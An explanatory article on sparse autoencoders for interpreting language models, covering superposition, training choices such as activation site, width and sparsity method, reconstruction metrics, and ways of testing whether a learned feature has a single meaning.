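# Sparse autoencoder features and the single activation site each autoencoder explains

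## Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from one place inside the larger network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or an apostrophe, which the raw numbers seldom do.

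Sparse autoencoders are a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and by which internal steps. Two papers established the technique for language models within weeks of each other in 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic). In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues) reviewed 138 studies.

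### Where the vectors come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer, the design behind models such as GPT-3, first looks up a vector for each token and then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

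Each attention head carries information between tokens by reading from one token's vector and writing to another's. An MLP block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, applies a non-linear function to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

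Both blocks add their output to the token's vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no computing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An activation site is one place in the network where a researcher can read off a vector for every token. Even a small transformer has many. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and OpenAI's code for its own GPT-2 autoencoders distinguishes five sites in each layer:

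- the output of the attention block
- the residual stream just after that output joins it
- the MLP neurons after their non-linearity
- the MLP output
- the residual stream at the end of the layer

That makes 60 sites. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, covers three sites per layer, or 78 across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The vectors at these sites hold different things. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the residual stream contains accumulated information, while an attention or MLP output is the contribution of one component.

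### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading a vector one entry at a time mostly fails. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron would respond to only one concept, meaning some property of the input. Single entries are even less likely to be meaningful in the residual stream, because its axes are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behavior.

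One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. An *n*-dimensional space can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If the network gives each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, measuring one concept also picks up faint traces of others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this interference in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and argue that a network can tolerate it when concepts are rare, because overlapping concepts seldom occur together.

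The evidence in "Toy Models of Superposition" comes from tiny networks that compress a list of concept values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list through a ReLU. When the concepts were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions and five concepts of unequal importance represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important concepts each appeared on 5% of inputs, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Purely linear networks never represented more concepts than they had dimensions. The ReLU matters because it sets to zero the negative values that interference produces.

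Language seems to meet the sparsity condition, since many of the things a model knows about, such as minor public figures, appear in fewer than one token in a million. But Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks, and they thought it very unclear how much of what they found would carry over to real ones.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four concepts that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for one concept and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the two-concept neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

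### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions, and the task is to work out the directions from a large number of examples. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. An SAE attempts it with two matrices. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

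The first equation, the encoder, turns $x$ into a code with $M$ entries, one per feature. The width $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that detects feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that the feature writes. The decoder multiplies each $d_i$ by entry $i$ of the code and sums the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to the same 512 neurons. Many papers call the learned unit a "latent" instead of a "feature" to distinguish it from the concept it may represent.

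Training lowers the average of a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Designers usually hold each $d_i$ at length one, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions long and the code entries small. Cunningham and colleagues also made the encoder the transpose of the decoder, so that the same direction detects a feature and adds it to the reconstruction. That halved memory use and did not hurt performance on the residual stream, though they saw some loss on MLP activations. Later designs change the non-linearity and the penalty but keep this outline.

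The loss does not measure meaning, but its sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect one meaning per feature. With more features than dimensions, many different codes can rebuild the same vector, so accuracy alone cannot determine which code is right. If the model built the vector from a few concept directions, a code that lists only those concepts will be among the sparsest available, and the penalty should push training towards it. A feature that mixed Korean text with HTTP requests would need other features to correct it whenever it fired, and each correction would add to the penalty.

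### Three concepts in two dimensions

The argument can be checked by hand on a site with two dimensions. Suppose the model represents three concepts there, with the directions

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-\tfrac12,\; 0.866), \quad d_3 = (-\tfrac12,\; -0.866),$$

which lie 120 degrees apart. This is the equilateral triangle that Elhage and colleagues identify as the best layout for three equally important and equally rare concepts. Any two of the directions have an inner product of −½. The second coordinate, read as if it were a neuron, goes up for concept 2 and down for concept 3, so it has no single meaning.

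Suppose an SAE has three features with exactly these directions, an encoder equal to the decoder, a ReLU and no bias. The input $2d_1 = (2, 0)$ has inner products 2, −1 and −1 with the three directions. The ReLU turns these into the code (2, 0, 0), which the decoder maps back to exactly $2d_1$. Other codes also decode to $2d_1$ because the three directions add up to zero. One is (3, 1, 1), but its penalty is $5\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$, so the penalty here favors the code in which only the feature for the concept present is active.

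The encoder underestimates both concepts when two are present at once. The input $d_1 + d_2 = (0.5,\, 0.866)$ has inner products 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which give the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns (0.25, 0.433), which has the right direction but half the length. The code (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct the input correctly, but the encoder doesn't produce it because each concept lowers the other's inner product by 0.5. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this input, but the first input would then be reconstructed at twice its length. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions sum to the zero vector and no encoder could recover them.

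So the method works only if few concepts are active at once. If each of the three concepts appears independently on 5% of tokens, only about one in twenty of the tokens with any concept has more than one. If each appears on 50% of tokens, more than half of the tokens with any concept have more than one.

The L1 penalty also slightly distorts the easy case. For the input $2d_1$, the code entry $a$ that minimises $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is $2 - \lambda/2$, which is less than the true value of 2. Lamsiyah and colleagues note this shrinkage as a side effect of the penalty, and several later designs were intended to avoid it.

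### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Most SAE papers judge a dictionary first by how sparse its codes are and how well they rebuild the activation. L0 is the average number of features active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x)\|_0.$$

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, with $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

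In the two-dimensional example, suppose the inputs $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ and $d_1 + d_2$ arrive equally often. L0 is then 1.25. The SAE returns one input in four at half its size, but the explained variance is still 14/15, or 93%, because the mean squared error is only 1/16 against a variance of 15/16.

Explained variance also treats all directions alike, whether or not the rest of the model uses them. Loss recovered looks at the model's predictions. A researcher runs the model on held-out text, puts the reconstruction in place of the activation, and measures the cross-entropy (CE), which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In a form equivalent to the one in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024),

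$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the clean run leaves the model alone and the zero run replaces the activation by zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a row of zeros scores 0. The score can also go negative, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, when the reconstruction does more damage than zeros would.

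Zeros are a very weak baseline, so a score close to 1 is easy to get. If a model's loss rises from 3 to 10 when zeros replace the activations at the site, an SAE that raises the loss to 3.14 recovers 98% of that difference, but an increase of 0.14 is still a serious drop in quality for a language model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place had the loss one would expect from 10% of its pretraining compute.

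The plain increase in cross-entropy is harder to misread. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists it for nine models. Standard SAEs increase GPT-2's cross-entropy by 0.081 nats (units of natural logarithm) per prediction, equivalent to a drop of about 8% in the geometric mean probability of the correct token. For Pythia-6.9B, the increase is 0.238 nats, a drop of about 21%.

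Even this number needs care when comparing sites. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs did, although the share of variance left unexplained was roughly the same. They conjecture that this is because earlier layers affect later ones only through the stream, whereas one block's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it does limited harm.

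A good score on these measures also does not establish that each feature has a single meaning. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared five SAE designs on artificial data with known concepts. The design with the best explained variance matched the true concepts poorly, and the one that matched them best had poor explained variance. *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for SAEs on language models, treats the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as a necessary but insufficient check.

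The training loss depends only on the vector $x$ from one site, not on the rest of the network. Because training had not used the features' downstream effects, Bricken and colleagues used those effects afterwards as an independent check. Their model had a single layer, so it had only one set of MLP neurons to explain. The public collection *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders* covers two kinds of site in GPT-2 small and needs a separate autoencoder for each kind in every layer, 24 in all for a given width. Each autoencoder breaks up the vectors at one point in one layer.

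## Choosing a site and training a dictionary there

Training a sparse autoencoder starts with choosing a site, which determines the length of the activation vectors and limits the concepts that the dictionary can contain. The remaining steps are much the same at every site: collecting activations, shuffling and normalising them, choosing a width and a sparsity, training, checking for features that never fire, and measuring how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

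### What each site supplies

Researchers mostly choose among four sites, two of which, the hidden units and the output, are in the MLP block. The hidden units are the block's neurons, read after the non-linearity, and there are usually several times as many of them as entries in the residual stream. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues has 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 entries. An SAE with $M$ features for vectors of length $n$ has about $2nM$ weights, so in that model a dictionary of 4,096 features needs 4.2 million weights on the neurons and 1.0 million on the residual stream. The MLP output is the same length as the residual stream, so a dictionary there also needs 1.0 million.

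Each head in an attention block produces a short vector, and a matrix called the output projection turns these vectors into one update for the stream. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) join the head vectors end to end before this projection and train a single SAE on the result. Each part of the joined vector comes from a known head, so a researcher can see which heads a feature draws on. This is harder to see after the projection, which adds the heads' contributions together.

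A dictionary on the residual stream can show that a concept is present but not which block put it there.

The features researchers have found differ considerably between runs. On the MLP neurons of their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found features for DNA sequences and hundreds of features for the word "the", each tied to a context such as physics or mathematics. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes features from the middle of a much larger model's residual stream, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and for security flaws in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Because the two models differ so much in size, the site alone can't explain the difference in features.

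The OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares dictionaries of the same width and sparsity trained at different layers of GPT-2 small. Features from early layers were the easiest to explain with simple token patterns. Features from later layers did better on a set of 61 classification tasks, and switching off a later-layer feature changed fewer of the model's output scores.

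### How three runs justified their site

Bricken and colleagues chose MLP neurons because they saw no way to avoid analysing them. Earlier work had analysed a one-layer, attention-only model without breaking up any hidden vectors, but that approach fails once the model has an MLP block. Using a single layer let experiments run with little compute and made each feature's effect on the output scores nearly linear. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this linearity might make the results less likely to hold in deeper models.

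Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The stream is narrower than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle layer to hold abstract concepts. They also hoped to reduce the problem of cross-layer superposition, in which the model spreads one concept over several layers so that no single layer fully represents it. The stream adds up the output of all earlier blocks, so it combines pieces that those blocks wrote separately, but it lacks the pieces that later blocks write.

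*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses GPT-4 activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. The OpenAI team wanted a layer late enough to contain many concepts but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, they used layer 8 of 12, after early dictionaries trained on the last layer turned out worse.

| Run | The one site explained | Width | Training data | Result |
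|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion vectors | Wider dictionaries kept turning up new and rarer features |
| Templeton and colleagues | Residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | Number of steps for the widest run chosen from scaling laws | At least 65% of variance explained, with fewer than 300 features active per token |
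| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | 7% of features dead; GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place matched 10% of its pretraining compute |

The mid-to-late residual stream became the default mostly because training there took little compute and researchers argued that abstract concepts should be found there. There is little direct evidence on depth, and some of it counts against later layers. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations with their reconstruction did more damage the deeper the layer was. McDougall and colleagues instead train dictionaries of two widths at every layer and a fuller range at four layers, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

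### Collecting, shuffling and normalising the activations

Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept the MLP vectors of 250 tokens from each, which gave them 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that every batch of 8,192 mixed many passages. Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens share a subject, and a batch from one cookery article would skew the dictionary towards cookery. Training ran for a million steps and used about 8.2 billion of the vectors, each only once. The team also found that repeating data, or taking too many tokens from each passage, left more features unused.

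The training text should resemble the text the dictionary will later be used to explain. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public datasets, had the model write the replies, and continued training the base model's dictionaries on the resulting activations.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used passages of only 64 tokens, which it acknowledges may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. It also found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream carries more concepts by then. A dictionary's score on short passages may therefore overstate how well it reconstructs long documents.

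Activation vectors can differ in length between sites by several orders of magnitude, which changes the effect of a given sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. If every activation becomes ten times longer, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty grows only tenfold, so with the same $\lambda$ the penalty has a tenth of its former weight relative to the error. A penalty that counts active features would not grow at all, so its relative weight would fall to a hundredth.

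McDougall and colleagues divide all the vectors from a site by one constant, chosen so that their mean squared length is one. This lets them reuse their settings at other sites, and after training they fold the constant into the SAE's weights. Templeton and colleagues also use one constant per site. The OpenAI team instead scales each vector separately to length one. That discards differences in length between tokens but keeps the first token of a passage from dominating the error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others.

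### Width and sparsity

Training compute grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations of the two and found that the lowest loss they could reach fell as a power law in compute. As the compute budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead examined how many tokens a dictionary needs before it stops improving. For GPT-4, that number grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so doubling the features takes about 1.6 times the tokens and 3.1 times the compute. The OpenAI team lacked the compute to train its 16-million-feature dictionary that far.

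Lower reconstruction error at a larger width is weak evidence of a better dictionary. An SAE with unlimited width could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct each one perfectly with one feature active, memorising the activations without finding any structure in them.

An SAE can have too many or too few features active at once. When the OpenAI team let 512 features fire on each token of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, many features fired very often and were noticeably harder to interpret. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with too few active features on artificial data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Some concepts lie along a curve instead of a single direction. The days of the week, for example, form a loop in a language model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues placed known curved shapes in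 a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 features on mixtures of them. Small groups of features captured the shapes best when about four features were active per input. With fewer, the SAE split each shape among unrelated groups, and with more, redundant features fired together.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance the right L0, the average number of features active per input. McDougall and colleagues release dictionaries with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 at their four main depths and leave the choice to the user.

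### L1, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka training

The original design combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty. It is simple, but it shrinks the code entries, and a researcher can reach a desired L0 only by adjusting $\lambda$ and training again. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* includes a direct test of the shrinkage. The OpenAI team fixed the decoder and the set of active features in trained SAEs, then searched for the activation strengths that minimized the error. For ReLU SAEs, these were higher on average than the encoder's.

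Their alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The loss has no sparsity penalty to shrink the entries, and the designer sets L0 directly. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, TopK with $k = 1$ reconstructs $2d_1$ exactly, but for the input $d_1 + d_2$ it can keep only one of the two concepts.

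The main drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of active features, so a comma gets as many as a word dense with meaning. The SAE also adapts to its training value of $k$, and the error grows substantially if a user later allows many more features. Adding a second reconstruction loss at $4k$ fixes this but slightly reduces accuracy at $k$ itself. TopK remains in use. *Llama Scope* (2024) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, adopted it specifically to avoid shrinkage.

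JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary. Each feature $i$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose overlap with other concepts gives a feature a false reading of 0.3, while its own concept gives a reading of 2. A ReLU with a bias of −1 removes the false reading but reduces the true one to 1. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 also removes the false reading but leaves the true one at 2.

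McDougall and colleagues pair this function with a penalty on the number of active features. The penalty is the same for strong and weak activations, so it causes no shrinkage. A small change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives training no gradient. They therefore use an approximate gradient based on readings close to the threshold, and the width of that zone is another setting to choose. They penalise the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target. They also penalise features that fire too often, and a strong version of this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

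That last step may remove real information. In GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active features at layer 8 tracked how far into the passage a token was, and each fired on more than a third of tokens.

Matryoshka training changes the loss instead of the activation function. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The designer orders the features and picks several prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$, and the first $m$ features have to reconstruct the activation on their own for each of these lengths:

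$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2 .$$

Matryoshka training requires the early features to serve as a small dictionary, which favors general concepts, while later features can add detail. It is meant to reduce feature splitting, the tendency of a general feature to break into many narrow ones as the dictionary gets wider. The method requires extra reconstructions at every training step, and the full dictionary may be less accurate because training no longer optimizes its error alone. McDougall and colleagues use Matryoshka training but list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

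The published comparisons don't settle which design is best. On GPT-2 small with 32,768 features, the OpenAI team found that TopK did better than ReLU and a close relative of JumpReLU, and about as well as Gated SAEs, which use separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly. McDougall and colleagues call JumpReLU a slight improvement over other approaches. Each group prefers a design that it or its colleagues developed. These comparisons measure the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, not whether each feature has a single meaning.

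### Training and dead features

Training is ordinary gradient descent. McDougall and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with batches of 4,096 vectors and a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$ for every run. They start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then let the two diverge. They raise the sparsity coefficient from zero to its full value over the first 50,000 steps, so that features can become useful before the full penalty applies.

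Some features stop firing, and these dead features take up memory and compute without explaining anything. Templeton and colleagues and the OpenAI team both call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of the features in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, compared with 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest dictionary was about eight times as wide as the middle one but had only a bit over four times as many working features, about 12 million against 2.7 million.

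Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, they looked for features that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They then randomly sampled inputs, favouring those the SAE reconstructed badly, and reset each dead feature's direction to match one of them. They made the new encoder weights small so that the revived feature would fire only weakly at first, but the loss still jumped at each resampling.

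The method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* works continuously. The SAE leaves some error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on each input. An auxiliary loss trains a group of dead features, typically the 512 with the highest encoder readings, to predict that error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is their prediction and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. This adds about 10% to the compute. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in the team's tests. With the auxiliary loss and an encoder that started as the decoder's transpose, the figure for the GPT-4 dictionary was 7%.

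A count of dead features can miss features that fire but are useless. Bricken and colleagues found a separate cluster of features that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of these were interpretable. They recommend plotting a histogram of firing rates, which makes such a cluster easy to see.

### Measuring the reconstruction

The last step is to run the model on fresh text and compute L0, the unexplained variance and the increase in the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. At a similar share of unexplained variance, residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, as in the first Gemma Scope. Each site therefore needs its own threshold for an acceptable increase in loss.

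If the loss rises too much, a short second round of training can help. McDougall and colleagues do this for a few of their dictionaries by inserting the reconstruction into the running model and adding a term to the training objective for the difference between the model's predictions with and without it. Gradients pass back through the rest of the model, so the features adapt to what later layers use, but the dictionary still reads and rebuilds the vector at a single site.

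## Testing whether a feature has one meaning

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels. A researcher can see how strongly each feature fires on each token, but has to work out what concept, if any, it stands for. Researchers usually start by reading examples, then count how often the feature and the concept coincide, test a written label on new text, and finally change the feature to see whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label.

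### Reading examples from strong to weak

The passages that activate a feature most strongly, which most people examine first, can be misleading. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and show their other meanings only at lower activations. They therefore divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each.

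One member of the team rated the samples without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. His rubric covered how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted both the activations and the output tokens that the feature promoted, and how specific it was. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team regarded any score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it. The gap is large, but it rests on one rater, who was also an author. The team had also set aside 460 of the 4,096 features because they never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million.

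The explanations fitted activation intervals near the maximum better than weak ones, and the same happens in larger models. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet almost all refer to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes, objects that naming the feature after its top examples gives a false sense of security, because the feature mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. Both descriptions can be true if weak activations far outnumber strong ones.

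Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why a feature's label fits its weak activations less well. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might activate weakly on related ideas. The SAE might have separated two concepts imperfectly. Overlapping directions might cause interference, or the label might be slightly wrong. Reading examples rarely shows which explanation is correct.

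### Specificity and sensitivity

The next step is to count. Specificity, in the sense Bricken and colleagues use, is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Outside interpretability, these two quantities usually go by the names precision and recall. (Medical statistics uses "specificity" for the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves alone, which is close to 100% for almost any feature that seldom fires.)

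Their best-documented case is a feature for Arabic script, which is easy to check because the script has its own blocks of character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The table below applies these percentages to a million tokens, 1,300 of them in Arabic script. The numbers of firings are invented for illustration.

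| What counts as firing | Tokens that fire | Of these, in Arabic script | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above 0 | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 62% |
| Activation above 5 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 38% |

Raising the threshold improves precision and lowers recall, so neither number means much without the threshold. Accuracy is useless because a feature that never fired would be right on 99.87% of the tokens. For a rare concept, the correlation between firing and the concept's presence is close to the square root of precision times recall (0.71 in the first row), so it is high only when both are high. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and their test for Arabic script, over 40 million tokens.

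Precision matters more than recall when deciding whether a feature has one meaning. A feature that fires only on Arabic text but misses half of it still has a single meaning, although it would be a poor Arabic detector. In this case, other features accounted for some of the misses. The feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic-script feature did. When the tokenizer split a character into two tokens, the main feature fired on the second and another feature fired on the first.

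Other apparent errors came from how the tests defined the concept. A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its test, but the test also accepted hexadecimal strings, which had a separate feature in the dictionary. The test for the DNA feature was too narrow because it rejected sequences that contained spaces. The feature was right in nearly all the disagreements the team examined.

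Labels for abstract concepts can't be checked against character codes, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 for text unrelated to the label to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations were all graded as highly consistent with the labels, and the grades fell as activations weakened. The team had picked the four features for their straightforward meanings, so the result does not show how consistent a typical feature is.

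They found sensitivity harder to measure because they knew of no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is an easy test, though, because the sentence names the bridge.

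### Feature absorption

The training objective sometimes directly causes low recall. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one such failure, feature absorption. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines it as a case where a feature for a general concept fails to fire on more specific cases while other features take over its role.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a unit vector $s$ and the word "short" along a perpendicular unit vector $h$. If we ignore other properties, an ordinary S-word such as "sun" contributes $s$ to the activation, and "short" contributes $s + h$. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both contributions exactly.

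In the first dictionary, feature A writes $s$ and feature B writes $h$. Both fire on "short" with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. In the second, feature B writes the combined direction $(s+h)/\sqrt2$. It fires alone on "short" with strength $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The penalties are the same on every other S-word, so the second dictionary has the lower total. It is just as accurate because "short" never occurs without its first letter.

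A plain ReLU encoder can produce this behavior. If feature A detects along $s - h$, its activation is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Feature B can detect along $\sqrt2\,h$, so its activation is 0 for "sun" and $\sqrt2$ for "short". Replacing the L1 penalty with a count of active features does not remove the incentive, because the second dictionary uses one feature for "short" while the first uses two.

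Every token on which feature A fires, strongly or weakly, starts with S, so its precision is perfect and reading those examples will not reveal the S-words it misses. To find them, a researcher has to start from a list of S-words and check where the feature does not fire. Feature B is misleading in another way, since a label such as "the word 'short'" describes what triggers it but omits the first-letter information that it also writes. Switching feature B off would remove that information along with the information about the word itself.

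The Arabic-script feature does not fire on "al-", which resembles absorption. But the two features could also simply cover different inputs, and firing patterns alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Scoring a written explanation

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers automate the work. They give a language model passages on which a feature fires, and it writes an explanation of the feature. A model given only this explanation then predicts the feature's activations on held-out text. The score measures how closely the predictions match the actual activations.

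Bricken and colleagues used Claude for both steps, with 540 predictions per feature on passages drawn from the whole activation range. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. They also had a model use the explanations to judge which output tokens each feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Cunningham and colleagues used automated scoring and also found that SAE features were more interpretable than directions identified by other methods. Both studies compare features with weaker alternatives, and a feature can be much easier to explain than a neuron and still have two meanings.

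The test can reveal very little if the feature rarely fires in the held-out text. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 540 tokens has only about a 5% chance of including a firing. On a sample with no firings, an explanation that mentions Socrates but omits Los Angeles would get a perfect score by predicting that the feature never fires.

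Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by having a language model write new text from the explanation and checking whether the feature fires. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tests on explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. For features at layer 23 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, the Neuronpedia explanations scored 0.52 at predicting activations but only 0.12 at producing text that triggered the feature. The paper's own method, also called SAGE, uses language models to propose explanations and revise them after repeated tests. Its explanations scored 0.68 and 0.67. The comparison used only ten features per layer.

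One of their examples shows how a label can be too broad. Neuronpedia described a feature as detecting English contractions in "n't". It stayed silent on "won't" and "don't", and further tests narrowed the trigger to "can't". (The feature came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a block's output from its input, but the labelling problem is the same.)

A feature may score poorly because its explanation is poor. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several sets of explanations for features of Gemma 2 9B. At one layer, using the same dictionary throughout, text written from Neuronpedia's default explanations had a generative accuracy of 21%. Accuracy rose to 39% with explanations by GPT-5 and 46% with those by a model trained specifically for the task.

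That training can favor explanations that omit a feature's second meaning, because it rewards an explanation for the strongest activation that any of its generated texts produces. One text that strongly activates the feature is enough, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates could score very well.

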